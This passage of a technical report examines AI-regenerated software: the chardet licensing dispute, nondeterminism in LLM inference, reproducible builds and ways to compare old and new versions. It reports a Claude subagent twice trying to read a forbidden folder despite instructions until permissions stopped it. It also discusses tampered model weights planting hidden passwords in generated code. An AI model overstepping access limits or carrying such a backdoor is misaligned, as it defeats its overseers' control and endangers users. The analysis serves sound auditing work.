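For example, a testing tool can establish that certain tests passed on a certain version. If its report also includes a claim that a person approved the release, the strict form of the rule rejects the report, even if the signature is valid. A pass also doesn't cancel a failure on the same point. Koch presents this as a design and doesn't claim it has proved better in production. Admitting the evidence doesn't settle whether all of it together gives anyone authority to release the software.

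### Whether the generator saw the old code

The entry for other material the agent read covers an issue that became central to a dispute over chardet, a library with more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 under the LGPL, a license that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. The license had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. On 2 March 2026 Blanchard, who had maintained chardet since 2012, released the Claude-written version under the much more permissive MIT license. Two days later Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the license, because the people behind the rewrite knew the original code well.

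The traditional way to avoid this objection is a clean room, in which one team writes a specification and a second team, with no access to the original code, writes the new program from it (Meeker, *The Chardet Controversy*). Blanchard acknowledged that no such separation had existed, but said that the work began in an empty repository with "no access to the old source tree". Willison (2026) pointed out in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* that the project's own plan showed Claude consulting a file from the old version.

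Blanchard later reviewed the transcripts and published an access log. It lists five sessions in which Claude read old source files, although its summary mentions three. In three of the five, Blanchard had pointed Claude to the files. The largest exposure came in another session, when Claude's subagents fetched a 567-line file without being told to. Claude had already written the detection engine by then, and the log shows no access to the old version's core detection files.

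Claude had instructions not to look at the old code, but on the first day a subagent tried twice to list the folder containing it. Only the permission settings and Blanchard's refusal stopped it. In a regeneration test, access to the old code would make an incomplete specification look complete. A team that wants to keep the old code from the generator has to block access. It also needs an automatic log of what the agents read, because even the person running the project may not know.

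No log can cover what a model learned in training. Claude described much of chardet's internal design from memory, without opening any files, although it got some details wrong and invented names for others. The model version in the provenance record is the closest a team can get to recording what the model already knew.

Blanchard's main defense is that the new code is different. JPlag, a plagiarism detector, found at most 1.3% similarity with the previous release, whereas most earlier releases were more than 80% similar to the one before. Corbet doubts that such figures settle the matter. A translation into another programming language would also score low, yet most people would say it derives from the original. Blanchard's better argument is that the new version checks a text in a fixed sequence of stages, while the old one ran many detectors side by side.

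Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring that license, because nobody had identified protected material from the old code in the new version. Meeker thinks he is probably right. No court had ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite when Blanchard published the log. *chardet 7.7.0* (Blanchard, 2026) still describes the code as independent of the original. Blanchard summarises the American test for infringement as requiring both access to the original and substantial similarity. Reliable evidence that the generator had no access would therefore help anyone publishing such a rewrite, but it would have to cover the generator's training as well.

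The project's published history has changed too. On 24 March Blanchard switched to 0BSD, an even more permissive license, and announced that it also applied to the earlier releases of version 7. The entry for 7.0.0 in chardet's *Changelog* (2026) originally listed the license as MIT but now lists it as 0BSD. An earlier copy from chardet (2026) also credits some changes to Blanchard alone that the current one credits to "Dan Blanchard via Claude". The new credits are more informative, and Blanchard announced the license change, but someone who reads only the current entry for 7.0.0 would get its original license wrong. An append-only log would preserve both versions.

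Outsiders know less about some other rewrites. A developer reportedly used Claude to recreate seven Adobe applications and describes the results as clean-room work. Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, says it is unclear how much of the code Claude wrote, and outsiders can't yet confirm the process. According to a statement in Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), people copied unfinished code from Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's computers, and in some cases used language models to disguise the code's origin. The project is replacing its MIT license with the stricter GPL.

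If the shop owns the refund service's code, licensing doesn't prevent it from showing version 1 to the generator, which anchored regeneration requires. But the agent might also copy from a public library whose license the shop can't accept. From the log of what the agent read, the shop would know which sources to check for copied code.

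## Reproducing a generation

An auditor who has the provenance record for version 2 of the refund service may want to check it by repeating the run. The auditor must first decide which results should match the original.

| What should match | How to check it | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Text | run the generator again on the recorded inputs and compare the code | these inputs and this generator do produce this code, so a later edit is unlikely |
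| Behavior | run the generator several times and put every result through the same checks | the specification and generator dependably produce code that passes |
| Recorded steps (a replay) | run the agent program again with the stored model responses and tool results, without calling the model | these responses lead to this code, and the auditor can see where each decision came from |

Matching text is not evidence of quality, because an exact copy repeats any mistakes in the original. If version 2 pays a repeated request twice, the copy will too. Replaying stored responses works even after the model is no longer available, but it can't prove that the responses came from the model or show what another run would have produced. Programs can also behave alike without having the same text. All of Panda's programs passed their tests, although separate runs from one specification often produced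 quite different text.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

A language model writes one token at a time, which is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice, and at zero the software always takes the token with the highest score. People therefore expect the same prompt to give the same text. It often doesn't, because the scores themselves vary slightly:

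1. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In standard arithmetic on a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.
2. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most models split a long sum into parts, add up the parts simultaneously and combine the results. The way they split it depends on how much work they have.
3. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch changes with traffic, and this changes the split, the order of the additions and the rounding.
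4. Usually the same token still has the highest score. If two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can reverse them.
5. The model reads its own earlier output before choosing each new token, so one changed token can redirect everything after it.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to a forum summary of their post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They found that most operations give exactly the same result if the batch is the same, although many people had blamed the variation on the random order in which parts of a GPU finish their work. Answers also vary on servers with other kinds of processor, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

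Cankaya (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* after testing several kinds of GPU. Batch size could change a request's scores, but the text of the other requests never did. The only real randomness came from a few routines for compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

The batch isn't always the cause, however. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) got different texts from the same request, run alone each time, until they switched off one of the GPU maker's standard routines. At the 280th token, a score had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, so a different token ranked first.

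In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal load to see what happens after such a change. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but after the first difference there were hardly any runs of matching tokens.

The refund service has 4,000 lines, or perhaps 40,000 tokens. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing between runs (an invented rate), the chance of at least one change would be about 98%.

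A model's text may change and still give the right result. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a model solve 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. Its text differed between load levels on 790 problems, but its final answer differed on only 33. An auditor who requires identical text would therefore reject many runs that an auditor who checks behavior would accept.

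### Making the model repeatable

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 runs gave the same text. In one test reported in the forum discussion of that work, they increased a job's running time from 26 seconds to 42.

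SGLang, a program for running models on servers, now has a mode based on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also describes giving each request a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so that text can be repeatable even when the temperature is above zero.

With batch-invariant kernels, one request that needs exact repetition slows down every other request in its batch. Gond and colleagues measured this with eleven requests, only one of which needed it, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative, LLM-42, leaves the fast kernels in place and checks their work:

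1. The server writes a few dozen tokens in the normal way, without releasing them.
2. The model processes those tokens again in a block of fixed size, which always leads to the same order of additions.
3. The server releases the tokens up to the first disagreement, replaces the token that differs, and continues from there.

Checking is fast because the model can process all the tokens in a block at once, whereas it has to generate them one by one.

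BlockLock prevents the differences instead of correcting them. In its main version, the server pads each request to a fixed width and keeps the number of requests constant. The kernels always receive data of the same shape, so they add numbers in the same order even if the other requests change.

Detent relies on many fast kernels already being batch-invariant, but the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Detent analyses the code that selects them, finds the few values through which the batch affects the choice, and fixes those values before the server starts.

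Cankaya proposes letting the rounding vary and recording what causes it to vary. If the operator logs the batch size at every step, along with the hardware, software versions and other settings, an auditor can recreate those conditions and get exactly the same scores. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the scores bit for bit for several kinds of GPU. Because the rounding depends on the hardware and software, a false entry in the record could make the auditor's scores differ from the originals.

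| Method | Measured cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | 61.5% more time in the first test; 34% on average in SGLang | every request in the batch pays |
| LLM-42 | 2% less output with one protected request in eleven | can't reuse its work on earlier turns of a conversation |
| BlockLock, main version | 5–7% more time in the server program vLLM; 43.5% in one test with PyTorch | both runs need the same batch size and setup |
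| Detent | 8–11% more time per token on average | needs suitable kernels, and settings tuned to the traffic |
| Logging the batch size | one extra number per step | the auditor has to recreate the original conditions |

These slowdowns aren't directly comparable, because each comes from different models, workloads and hardware. On larger models spread over four GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's repeatable mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as its standard one. They also found that LLM-42, tested on a newer version of SGLang with only 2% of requests protected, took at least 15% longer than Detent, although Gond and colleagues had measured a slowdown of about 3% against the standard mode in their own version. Cankaya puts the throughput loss from the original batch-invariant kernels at about 20%, but an increase from 26 to 42 seconds is a 38% loss.

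LLM-42's limit matters for coding agents, which send the model a growing conversation at every step. BlockLock's tests didn't include mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Detent handles both cases. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and running a large model, and calls their overhead minimal. Exact repetition may therefore soon add very little overhead for teams that control the server.

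### What a repeatable model leaves open

A team that uses a provider's hosted model usually can't choose the kernels or see the batch size. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that OpenAI lets customers set a seed and returns a code that identifies the system's configuration, but promises only "mostly consistent" output. If the provider withdraws the model, the customer can't repeat the run at all.

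Running the model in-house solves that problem, but changing the number or version of the GPUs can still change the output considerably, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Agents also act on information from outside the model. The agent that wrote version 2 read 12 pages of the payment provider's documentation. If the provider has since edited one of them, an agent repeating the work will read different text. If that agent installs the newest payment library instead of version 6.0.3, it may find different functions. A test with a 30-second limit might pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one, and the agent might then rewrite correct code.

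The effect also works in the other direction. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that involved calling tools and found two in which a change in the batch changed the call itself. An agent that makes a different call gets a different answer, and everything it does afterwards may differ.

A team can prevent much of this by saving every tool result, fixing the version of every library and blocking access to the live web during a re-run. That makes the re-run more like a replay, except that the model still generates new responses.

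Repeatability helps an auditor verify one version, but it doesn't make version 2 resemble version 1. A deterministic model gives the same output for the same input, but the shop regenerates the service because the input has changed. Replacing 30 with 14 in requirement 12 could change the whole program, including the code that implements the other 39 requirements.

### Letting the code vary within a bounded step

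*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, October 2026) proposes controlled non-determinism. This approach accepts variation and lets a model work freely within a bounded step, but checks the result before anyone can build on it.

A generation step starts from an accepted state, such as a particular version of the requirements and code. Before the run, the team decides which properties of the result matter and which conditions they must meet. Let π(y) be the relevant properties of a result y, and C the conditions. Two results y and y′ count as equivalent if π(y) = π(y′), even if their code differs. The exit check accepts y only if π(y) satisfies C. The agent can't change C, and its work remains provisional until it passes the check.

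For example, an agent has to make a payment program reject invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers) with the error code 422. The agent must meet seven conditions, including keeping all earlier tests passing, adding no unapproved library and leaving the acceptance tests unchanged. It runs three times. The first version of the code meets every condition. The second uses an unapproved library, so the check rejects it even though it may work. The third is structured differently from the first but has the same relevant properties, so either the first or the third could become the official version.

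The requirement doesn't specify whether the program should accept an IBAN in lowercase letters, so two runs could both pass and still treat the same customer differently. The missing rule on repeated refund requests leaves a similar gap. Under the proposal, the difficulty is knowing which behavior matters rather than repeating the model's output. Regeneration tests can help with this.

The check also comes too late for anything the agent has already done outside the step. If an agent sends real payments while testing its code, rejecting the code won't recover the money. Mandl and colleagues therefore want teams to isolate such actions, make them reversible or check them in advance. Some agent products let another model approve actions, in which case the check itself may vary.

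Mandl and colleagues have not yet tested the approach in practice. It still fits full regeneration better than requiring identical text, because a team that replaces all its code already accepts that the text will change. If the provenance record also includes the agent's steps, an auditor does not need to regenerate the code to establish why the team accepted this version.

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that variation is useful in itself. A model represents a range of possible answers, and generating only one per prompt hides that range. They found that single deterministic runs made models look more reliable than they were and missed rare but dangerous outputs. Methods that compare several sampled lines of reasoning also performed worse when every line was the same.

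This is a good argument against judging a generator by one run at temperature zero, but not against repeatable kernels, because a team can run twenty different seeds and still reproduce any one of the results. Exact repetition also didn't make the model less accurate on the mathematics problems in Xin and colleagues' test, where accuracy was about the same in all modes. A regeneration test especially needs variation, because five agents with identical inputs and the same seed could produce five identical refund services, and comparing them would not expose gaps in the specification. The team should give each agent its own seed and record it.

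### Reproducible builds

A compiler usually translates model-written code into a program that a computer can run. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets the same program, bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists Debian, Tails and NixOS among the projects that have worked on this for years. Their main worry is a compromised build server, which could add malicious code to a program whose published source is clean. If several people build the program independently and get identical files, an attacker would have had to compromise all of their builds in the same way.

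Regenerated software adds a step, from specification to code, before the usual step from code to program. Established methods can make the second step reproducible. To reproduce the first, an auditor would need a model that gives the same output for the same input, its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output), and the tool results it originally received. The auditor could then confirm that the model wrote the recorded code from the recorded specification.

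Publishing the weights doesn't let anyone verify that they came from the stated training data and procedure, as Hatta notes. Researchers have reproduced the training of some smaller models exactly, but retraining a large one would cost far more than most auditors could afford. Even a perfect match would show only where the weights came from. It wouldn't reveal a harmful example in the training data, which would have the same effect both times.

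### Trusting trust

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in a 1984 lecture how a compiler could hide an attack that appears in nobody's source code. An attacker adds two rules to the compiler's source. The first makes the compiler insert a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. The second makes it insert both rules whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker compiles this source once and then deletes the rules from it, but the compiled compiler still contains them and adds them to every new version of itself that it compiles.

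Monperrus sees the same structure in generated software. Someone who tampers with a model's weights, the service that provides it or the machine it runs on could affect every program it generates without leaving a trace in the specification. The comparison is not exact, because a compiler produces machine code, which hardly anyone reads, whereas a model usually writes code that people can read. A hidden password in the refund service would have to appear somewhere in the 4,000 lines, but that protects the shop only if it keeps those lines and a person or tool examines them.

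A model could also pass the attack to its successor by writing the successor's training code or examples. An agent that rebuilds itself, as in Monperrus's experiment, is a weaker parallel because it rewrites only the small program around the model and keeps the same weights.

David A. Wheeler devised diverse double-compiling, a test for Thompson's attack. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T a second compiler of independent origin.

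1. Compile s with T. The result, X, should do the same job as A, although its machine code may look quite different because T translated it.
2. Compile s again, this time with X, to get Y.
3. Compare Y with A. If A is what its makers get by compiling s with itself, and builds are reproducible, the two should be identical.

If A contains Thompson's hidden rules, Y will differ from A unless T contains the same rules. A match shows that A corresponds to its source, so reading the source is enough to find out what A does.

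The test doesn't work on a language model, because the weights have no readable source to use as s. It also assumes that every program has one correct meaning, so that two uncompromised compilers produce equivalent results. But two uncompromised models can write different refund services from the same 40 requirements, and both may be correct where the requirements don't specify the behavior.

The shop could still run a weaker check by having a model from another developer build the service too and comparing how the two versions behave. This could expose a crude attack or an accidental bias in one model. It would probably miss a secret password that works for only one customer number, because no ordinary input would trigger it. It could also miss mistakes that both models make, since Almeida and colleagues found that models from different developers can share mistakes.

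### Keeping the code

Monperrus suggests that a team can treat generated code like a compiled program and rebuild it from the specification when needed, instead of storing every version. StrongDM publishes only the specification for its Attractor system, which is about 34,900 words long. This is a reasonable way to let others build their own version, but it doesn't preserve the exact program that ran in a particular shop on a particular day.

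Monperrus's conditions for a trustworthy build are that the team fixes the model version, declares every input and logs the whole run. Even then, a hosted model may not generate the same code again, and his experiment didn't test exact reproduction.

Storing the refund service's code costs so little that the shop has little reason to take the risk. At 40 characters per line, 4,000 lines come to about 160 kilobytes, and a year of weekly versions to about 8 megabytes. The shop should store the exact code of every version it releases, with its libraries and build instructions, for as long as anyone might dispute a refund. It can still treat the code as disposable in development by deleting it from the working folder and forbidding programmers to edit it.

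Stored model responses and tool results take up more space and may contain passwords or customer data, so the shop might reasonably keep them for a shorter time. Once they were deleted, the shop could no longer replay the run, but it could still test the program. If a customer complains in June about a double refund from March, an investigator can send the same request twice to the March code and see whether it issues two refunds, even if the model that wrote the code no longer exists.

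## Comparing the new version with the old one

A team that stores the exact code of every release can run version 2 beside version 1. The team can learn little about what changed for customers from the line diff, which shows about 4,000 lines removed and 4,000 added. The table lists five things the team can compare instead, even when every line is different, with invented results for the refund service.

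| What the team compares | What it reveals | What it can miss | Refund service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | the change people intended | what the generator did with unchanged requirements | requirement 12: 30 days becomes 14 |
| Public interface | missing fields, changed formats, new error codes | a familiar request that now has a different effect | no difference |
| Dependencies and permissions | new libraries, and new or lost access to data and networks | new uses of access that both versions have | version 2 never reads the list of paid requests |
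| Performance | slower answers, higher memory use and running costs | problems under loads nobody tried | 1% of answers take over two seconds, up from almost none |
| Behavior | different results from the same inputs | inputs nobody tried | version 2 pays a repeated request twice, if the inputs include one |

The specification diff is a single line here, but it can be large even when nobody meant to change what the program should do. *Dude, Where's My Code?* (2026) describes a project that regenerates standard Unix utilities in Go. Between two generations of `sort`, the author reorganised the requirements under headings such as "comparison modes and stability" but kept their content. A text comparison reports every moved line, and someone still has to judge whether the meaning is the same.

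**Public interface.** A program can compare two interfaces only if their descriptions are precise. According to The Phoenix Architecture's *Evaluations Are the Real Codebase* (2025), an essay on Fowler's site, "The API returns user data" is too vague, but a list of fields with their types and formats is a usable contract. The team should derive version 2's description from the running program, because comparing descriptions derived from the specifications would only repeat the specification diff. This comparison can still miss changes in behavior. For example, version 2 of the refund service still accepts a request ID but ignores it, so its interface looks unchanged.

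**Dependencies and permissions.** Security reviewers usually look for additions, such as a new library or network address. In regenerated code, a loss can matter just as much, for example if the new version no longer reads the list of paid requests. Both versions may have permission to read that list, so the team has to compare what each one accesses while it runs.

Some performance differences show up only after a long run. Bun's old version leaked about 3 MB of memory with every build inside one process. When Sumner ran 2,000 builds in a row, the old version ended at 6,745 MB and the new one at 609 MB.

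A slowdown can also change behavior. Suppose the customer's app times out after two seconds and resends the request. If 1% of answers now take longer than that, version 2 still meets its objective that 99% of answers arrive in time. But the app will resend one request in 100, up from one in 20,000, and version 2 may pay each resent request twice. Requests recorded while version 1 was running won't include these extra repeats.

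### Replaying recorded requests

Behavioral comparison means running both versions on the same inputs and examining where their outputs differ. For a service like refunds, it could go as follows:

1. **Record real inputs.** Save an unbroken stretch of requests with their order and times, and a copy of the stored data from just before the first one. Replace customers' details with substitutes, using the same substitute each time a value appears.
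2. **Isolate both versions.** Give each one its own copy of the data, a clock set to the dates of the recording, and a stand-in for the payment provider that logs payments without making them.
3. **Run version 1 twice.** It will disagree with itself on things like refund numbers and times of day. These differences are noise.
4. **Normalize the noise.** Write rules that remove those differences and as little else as possible.
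5. **Run version 2 and compare.** Include the answers, the logged payments and the stored data at the end.
6. **Match the differences to requirements.** For each requirement that changed, work out which requests should now have a different result. All of those should differ, and for that reason only.
7. **Explain the rest.** Any remaining difference is a fault in version 2, a fault in version 1 that version 2 happens to correct, or an unwritten requirement.

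The fourth step can easily hide the fault the team is looking for. When a request arrives twice, version 1 returns the earlier answer with the same refund number, while version 2 makes a second payment with a new number. If the team deletes all refund numbers before comparing, the two versions' answers look identical. Relabeling the numbers in order of appearance is safer, because version 1's answers then both contain A, while version 2's contain A and B. The logged payments would also reveal the fault, which is a good reason to compare more than the answers.

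Comparisons of numerical programs need tolerances, because a rewrite may round differently. A tiny discrepancy in a simulated pressure may be acceptable, but refund amounts should match exactly. In *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, the AI company Mistral describes helping an energy operator move 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++. The program simulates underground reservoirs and had no test suite, so the team built a harness that compared numerical results from the two versions.

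Now suppose the shop replays 60,000 requests from February, when it still had only 40 requirements. (The numbers are invented.) With the original dates, the comparison doesn't test the change from 30 days to 14 at all. The longer wording of requirement 12 keeps the 30-day window for goods paid for before 1 March, and that covers every purchase in the recording. The team therefore also replays everything with all dates moved 90 days later. Over the two runs it finds three kinds of difference:

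| Difference | Requests | Changed requirement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| version 2 refuses digital goods on days 15 to 30 (later dates only) | 1,150 | 12 | expected |
| version 2 words a refusal differently | 640 | none | check whether any program reads the wording |
| version 2 pays a repeated request twice | 3 | none | stop the release, and add a requirement and a test |

The second row may be harmless, but by Hyrum's law some program may depend on the old wording. The third row is the serious one, and it has the fewest cases, only three. A reviewer who looked at 100 of the 1,793 differences at random would have about a 16% chance of seeing any of those three. Software should therefore set aside the differences that requirement 12 explains and group the others by cause, so that the reviewer sees one example of each group.

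### How many requests to replay

The shop was slightly lucky to find the double payments. Suppose one request in 20,000 is a repeat, so p = 1/20,000. The chance that a given request is not a repeat is 1 − p. If requests are independent, the chance that n of them include no repeats is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 10,000 requests this is 0.99995¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. The team would miss the fault 61% of the time, although a clean result from 10,000 real requests sounds reassuring. To bring the risk down to 5%, it has to solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

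n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 59,900

If the old and new versions respond differently to one request in 20,000, the team needs to compare about 60,000 independent requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a difference. In general, the number of requests needed is about 3/p, where p is the fraction of requests that trigger a difference, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Conversely, if 60,000 independent requests reveal no differences, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about one request in 20,000 triggers one.

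This calculation assumes that every repeat in the sample exposes the fault, but the fault is stateful, meaning it depends on what the service has stored from earlier requests. If the sample includes the second copy of a request without the first, version 1 has no record of an earlier payment, so both versions pay once and their results match.

That makes random sampling a poor choice. Suppose the shop has recorded 600,000 requests, including 30 repeats, and the team replays a random tenth of them, or 60,000. The sample has only a 1 in 100 chance of including both copies of a given pair, so the chance that it contains no complete pair is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If the team instead replays 60,000 consecutive requests, and starts with version 1's list of paid requests as it stood at the beginning of that run, the risk goes back to about 5%.

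Real repeats are probably not independent either, because one network failure can interrupt many customers at once. If repeats came in bursts of ten, there would be one burst per 200,000 requests, and by the same rule the team would need about 600,000 requests. Whole hours from many days are likely to be more informative than one long stretch from a quiet week. The replay also has to keep the original timing, or it will miss faults that occur only when two copies of a request arrive together.

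### Inputs the recording doesn't contain

When the team can cause a rare event, waiting for it wastes time. The team could send each of 10,000 recorded requests twice, and version 2 would fail on the first repeated request that qualifies for a refund. Someone has to think of this, but repeating, delaying and reordering messages are worth trying on any service, even one the tester doesn't know well.

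A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs. The Phoenix Architecture uses sorting as an example. An ordinary test checks that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3, while the property is that sorting any list gives the same elements in sorted order. For refunds, a property might be that repeating any request leaves the total paid unchanged. Such a test works on any implementation, in any language, and doesn't need version 1. But someone has to state the property, whereas a comparison with version 1 can expose a rule that nobody has put into words.

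Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and varies them further. After merging the Rust version of Bun, the team began fuzzing all of its parsers around the clock. By the time of Sumner's account, the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzers mostly look for crashes, so they can miss errors that don't cause one, such as a service paying twice. If the fuzzer gives each input to both versions, it can also report any difference in their behavior.

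Any of these checks can be too weak. As in a regeneration test, the team can first try them on a copy of the old program with a planted defect, which Anthropic (2026) also advises in a guide to moving code between languages. For example, the shop can switch off version 1's protection against double payment and replay its 10,000 recorded requests. It will probably see no difference, and so learn that its recording is too small before version 2 exists. Planted defects only cover faults that somebody has imagined, so checks that catch all of them may still miss others.

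### How teams checked real rewrites

Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *When Modernization Breaks Working Code*, measured what models do when they can't compare the new version's behavior with the old one's. They gave five models 100 files from an old version of the website software WordPress and asked them to rewrite the files for a current version of the language PHP while keeping the same behavior. The models saw one file at a time and couldn't run anything. The researchers applied 630 hidden checks. Of the original files, 83 passed every check unchanged, but only 59 passed after the best model's rewrite. Each model broke between 32 and 51 working files and repaired at most 10. A conventional rule-based tool, Rector, broke 7 and repaired 6.

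Most of the failed checks came from files that no longer loaded, so an agent that could run its own code would have noticed much of the damage. The result still supports including the unchanged program as a baseline, because a count of successful updates alone would not show how many files had been fine before.

Bun's existing tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the team could run them on the Rust version too. The Linux test suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, and reports that the team skipped or deleted no tests.

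The team did change some tests. One expected an error when a configuration file contained 25,000 nested tables, because the old version would have run out of stack, the working memory for nested calls. The Rust version used less stack and read the file, so the test failed because of an improvement. michaellady (2026) found in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* that the team recalibrated tests of this kind in the last 48 hours before merging. AI agents did part of that analysis, and it labels some of its claims as inference. Adjusting the test was reasonable, but once a team edits a test to suit the new version, passing it is no longer evidence that the two versions agree, so an auditor should get a list of such edits.

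michaellady also criticises the method more generally. The team's workflow used the existing tests as its standard and didn't record what the Zig version did for comparison with the Rust version, so it could miss any difference the tests didn't cover. Some of the 19 known regressions fit that description:

- One command printed the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`, because the new code mistook part of a link for a color marker. Comparing the text on the screen would have caught it.
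- The port left a temporary value in place that cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but a replay of small projects would have missed it.
- The same change exposed an old error in the Zig code that the models had faithfully copied. Rust crashed where most builds of the Zig version would have written past the end of a list. Comparing the versions can't find an old error as long as both behave the same way.

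During the port, agents listed 26 places where the Rust code diverged from the Zig, four of them serious. According to michaellady, the team deleted the list from the main codebase just before merging. An auditor would have wanted to see it, with a note of how the team dealt with each item. Within two days of the merge, the team also made a change that addressed 36 security findings. Some of those weaknesses may already have been in the Zig version. The team dropped three of the automatic fixes, two because they introduced new memory errors and one because it didn't fix the weakness.

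The count of 19 regressions dates from early July 2026. Claude Code had been using the Rust version since June, but on 19 July Bun still offered it only as a preview, according to Willison (2026). Wider use may well have turned up more regressions.

GitHub moved the Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust one component at a time, making 135 releases along the way, Engineer's Codex reports. This meant the team didn't have to compare two whole systems. New Rust components ran alongside the remaining TypeScript, so if a release had a problem, the most likely cause was the component that had just changed. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team checked 128 pull requests, or proposed changes, with automated tests and human review.

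The pull requests total more than 800,000 lines and average over 6,000 lines each, which is longer than the whole refund service. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no person read all the Rust. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times faster as a separate process and 6 to 21 times faster inside another program. Those figures compare performance but don't show whether the two runtimes behave alike.

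Most projects don't have tests like Bun's. When Mike Krieger moved an internal tool at Anthropic from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript, Claude wrote a script that compared the two versions on seven realistic scenarios. Krieger treated any change in behavior as a bug. After all seven scenarios matched, Claude wrote a broader set of tests and ran it on four successive nights, fixing whatever failed. Anthropic reports that these tests found small faults that the seven scenarios had missed and that no list of scenarios would have predicted.

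**The Claude Code modernization plugin.** This add-on for Anthropic's coding agent turns such checks into a fixed procedure. As Turner (2026), in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents*, describes it, Claude first extracts testable rules from the old code, citing where each one comes from, and a person approves the plan. After the rewrite, it runs both versions on identical inputs with declared tolerances, adds edge cases, and plants defects to see whether the tests catch them. It then gives one of three verdicts:

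- **Proven.**
- **Partly proven**, with a list of what is missing.
- **Not proven**, because nothing ran, the versions differed or a test failed.

An auditor shouldn't read "proven" as a mathematical proof, because it means only that the versions agreed on a limited set of inputs. Counting a comparison that never ran as "not proven" is sensible, since a report with no differences might otherwise look like a success. Extracting rules from the old code might also have uncovered the refund service's protection against double payment. But the procedure is for rewrites that should preserve behavior. Version 2 is supposed to differ on 1,150 of the requests with later dates, so the shop would need to tell the tool which differences to expect.

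**Repeated regeneration.** The Unix utilities in *Dude, Where's My Code?* are a closer match for regeneration as this report uses the term. Over six weeks, agents made 46 generation runs for a project of about 50,000 lines, and the author compared the results with GNU coreutils, the long-established versions of the same programs. The author says the code passed every time. In total the runs produced 320,000 lines, or about 7,000 per run, so most of them can't have rebuilt the entire project. (The article first gave the total as 1.5 million, a figure supplied by Claude.)

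The reference for the utilities stayed the same for all 46 runs, but the refund service has no such fixed reference. If the shop compares each version only with the previous one, it will miss any bug that both share, such as paying a refund twice. Small differences that the team accepts one at a time can also add up over a year. The shop should therefore keep a set of recorded requests with approved results and replay it for every version, changing a result only when a requirement changes.

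### When the requirement is new

In all of these projects, people could find the right answer by running an existing program. Engineer's Codex argues that building something new is harder for agents because there is often no comparable way to verify the result. *Dude, Where's My Code?* also expresses doubt that the method works for every project, since most have no reference program.

The change from 30 days to 14 is only slightly harder to check than a pure rewrite. Version 1 is wrong about digital goods on days 15 to 30, but requirement 12 states the correct result, and version 1 is still a good reference for everything else.

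Suppose the shop instead adds a requirement that customers can choose store credit worth 110% of the price rather than a refund. None of the recorded requests is for credit, and version 1 can't process one. Replaying old requests can still show that ordinary refunds work as before, but it can't test the new feature. To test that, someone who knows the business has to work out examples by hand, preferably before seeing the generator's output. If the team generates the service several times and compares the results, it may also find questions that the requirement leaves open.

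The specification already raises one of those questions. It contains the invariant that refunds for a purchase never add up to more than its price, and $11 of credit for a $10 game breaks it if credit counts as a refund. A generator could refuse the credit, cap it at $10 or ignore the invariant, and the team can't learn which the shop wanted by comparing the result with version 1. The team has to settle that in the specification first. Even then, the specification's examples may leave out something customers do, so a gradual release is more important for new behavior than for a rewrite of old behavior.

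## Deciding what people review and what machines check

After comparing the two versions, the shop has one changed requirement, a list of differences in behavior and about 4,000 lines of new code. Someone has to approve the release, and how much of this they can read depends mainly on how much time they have.

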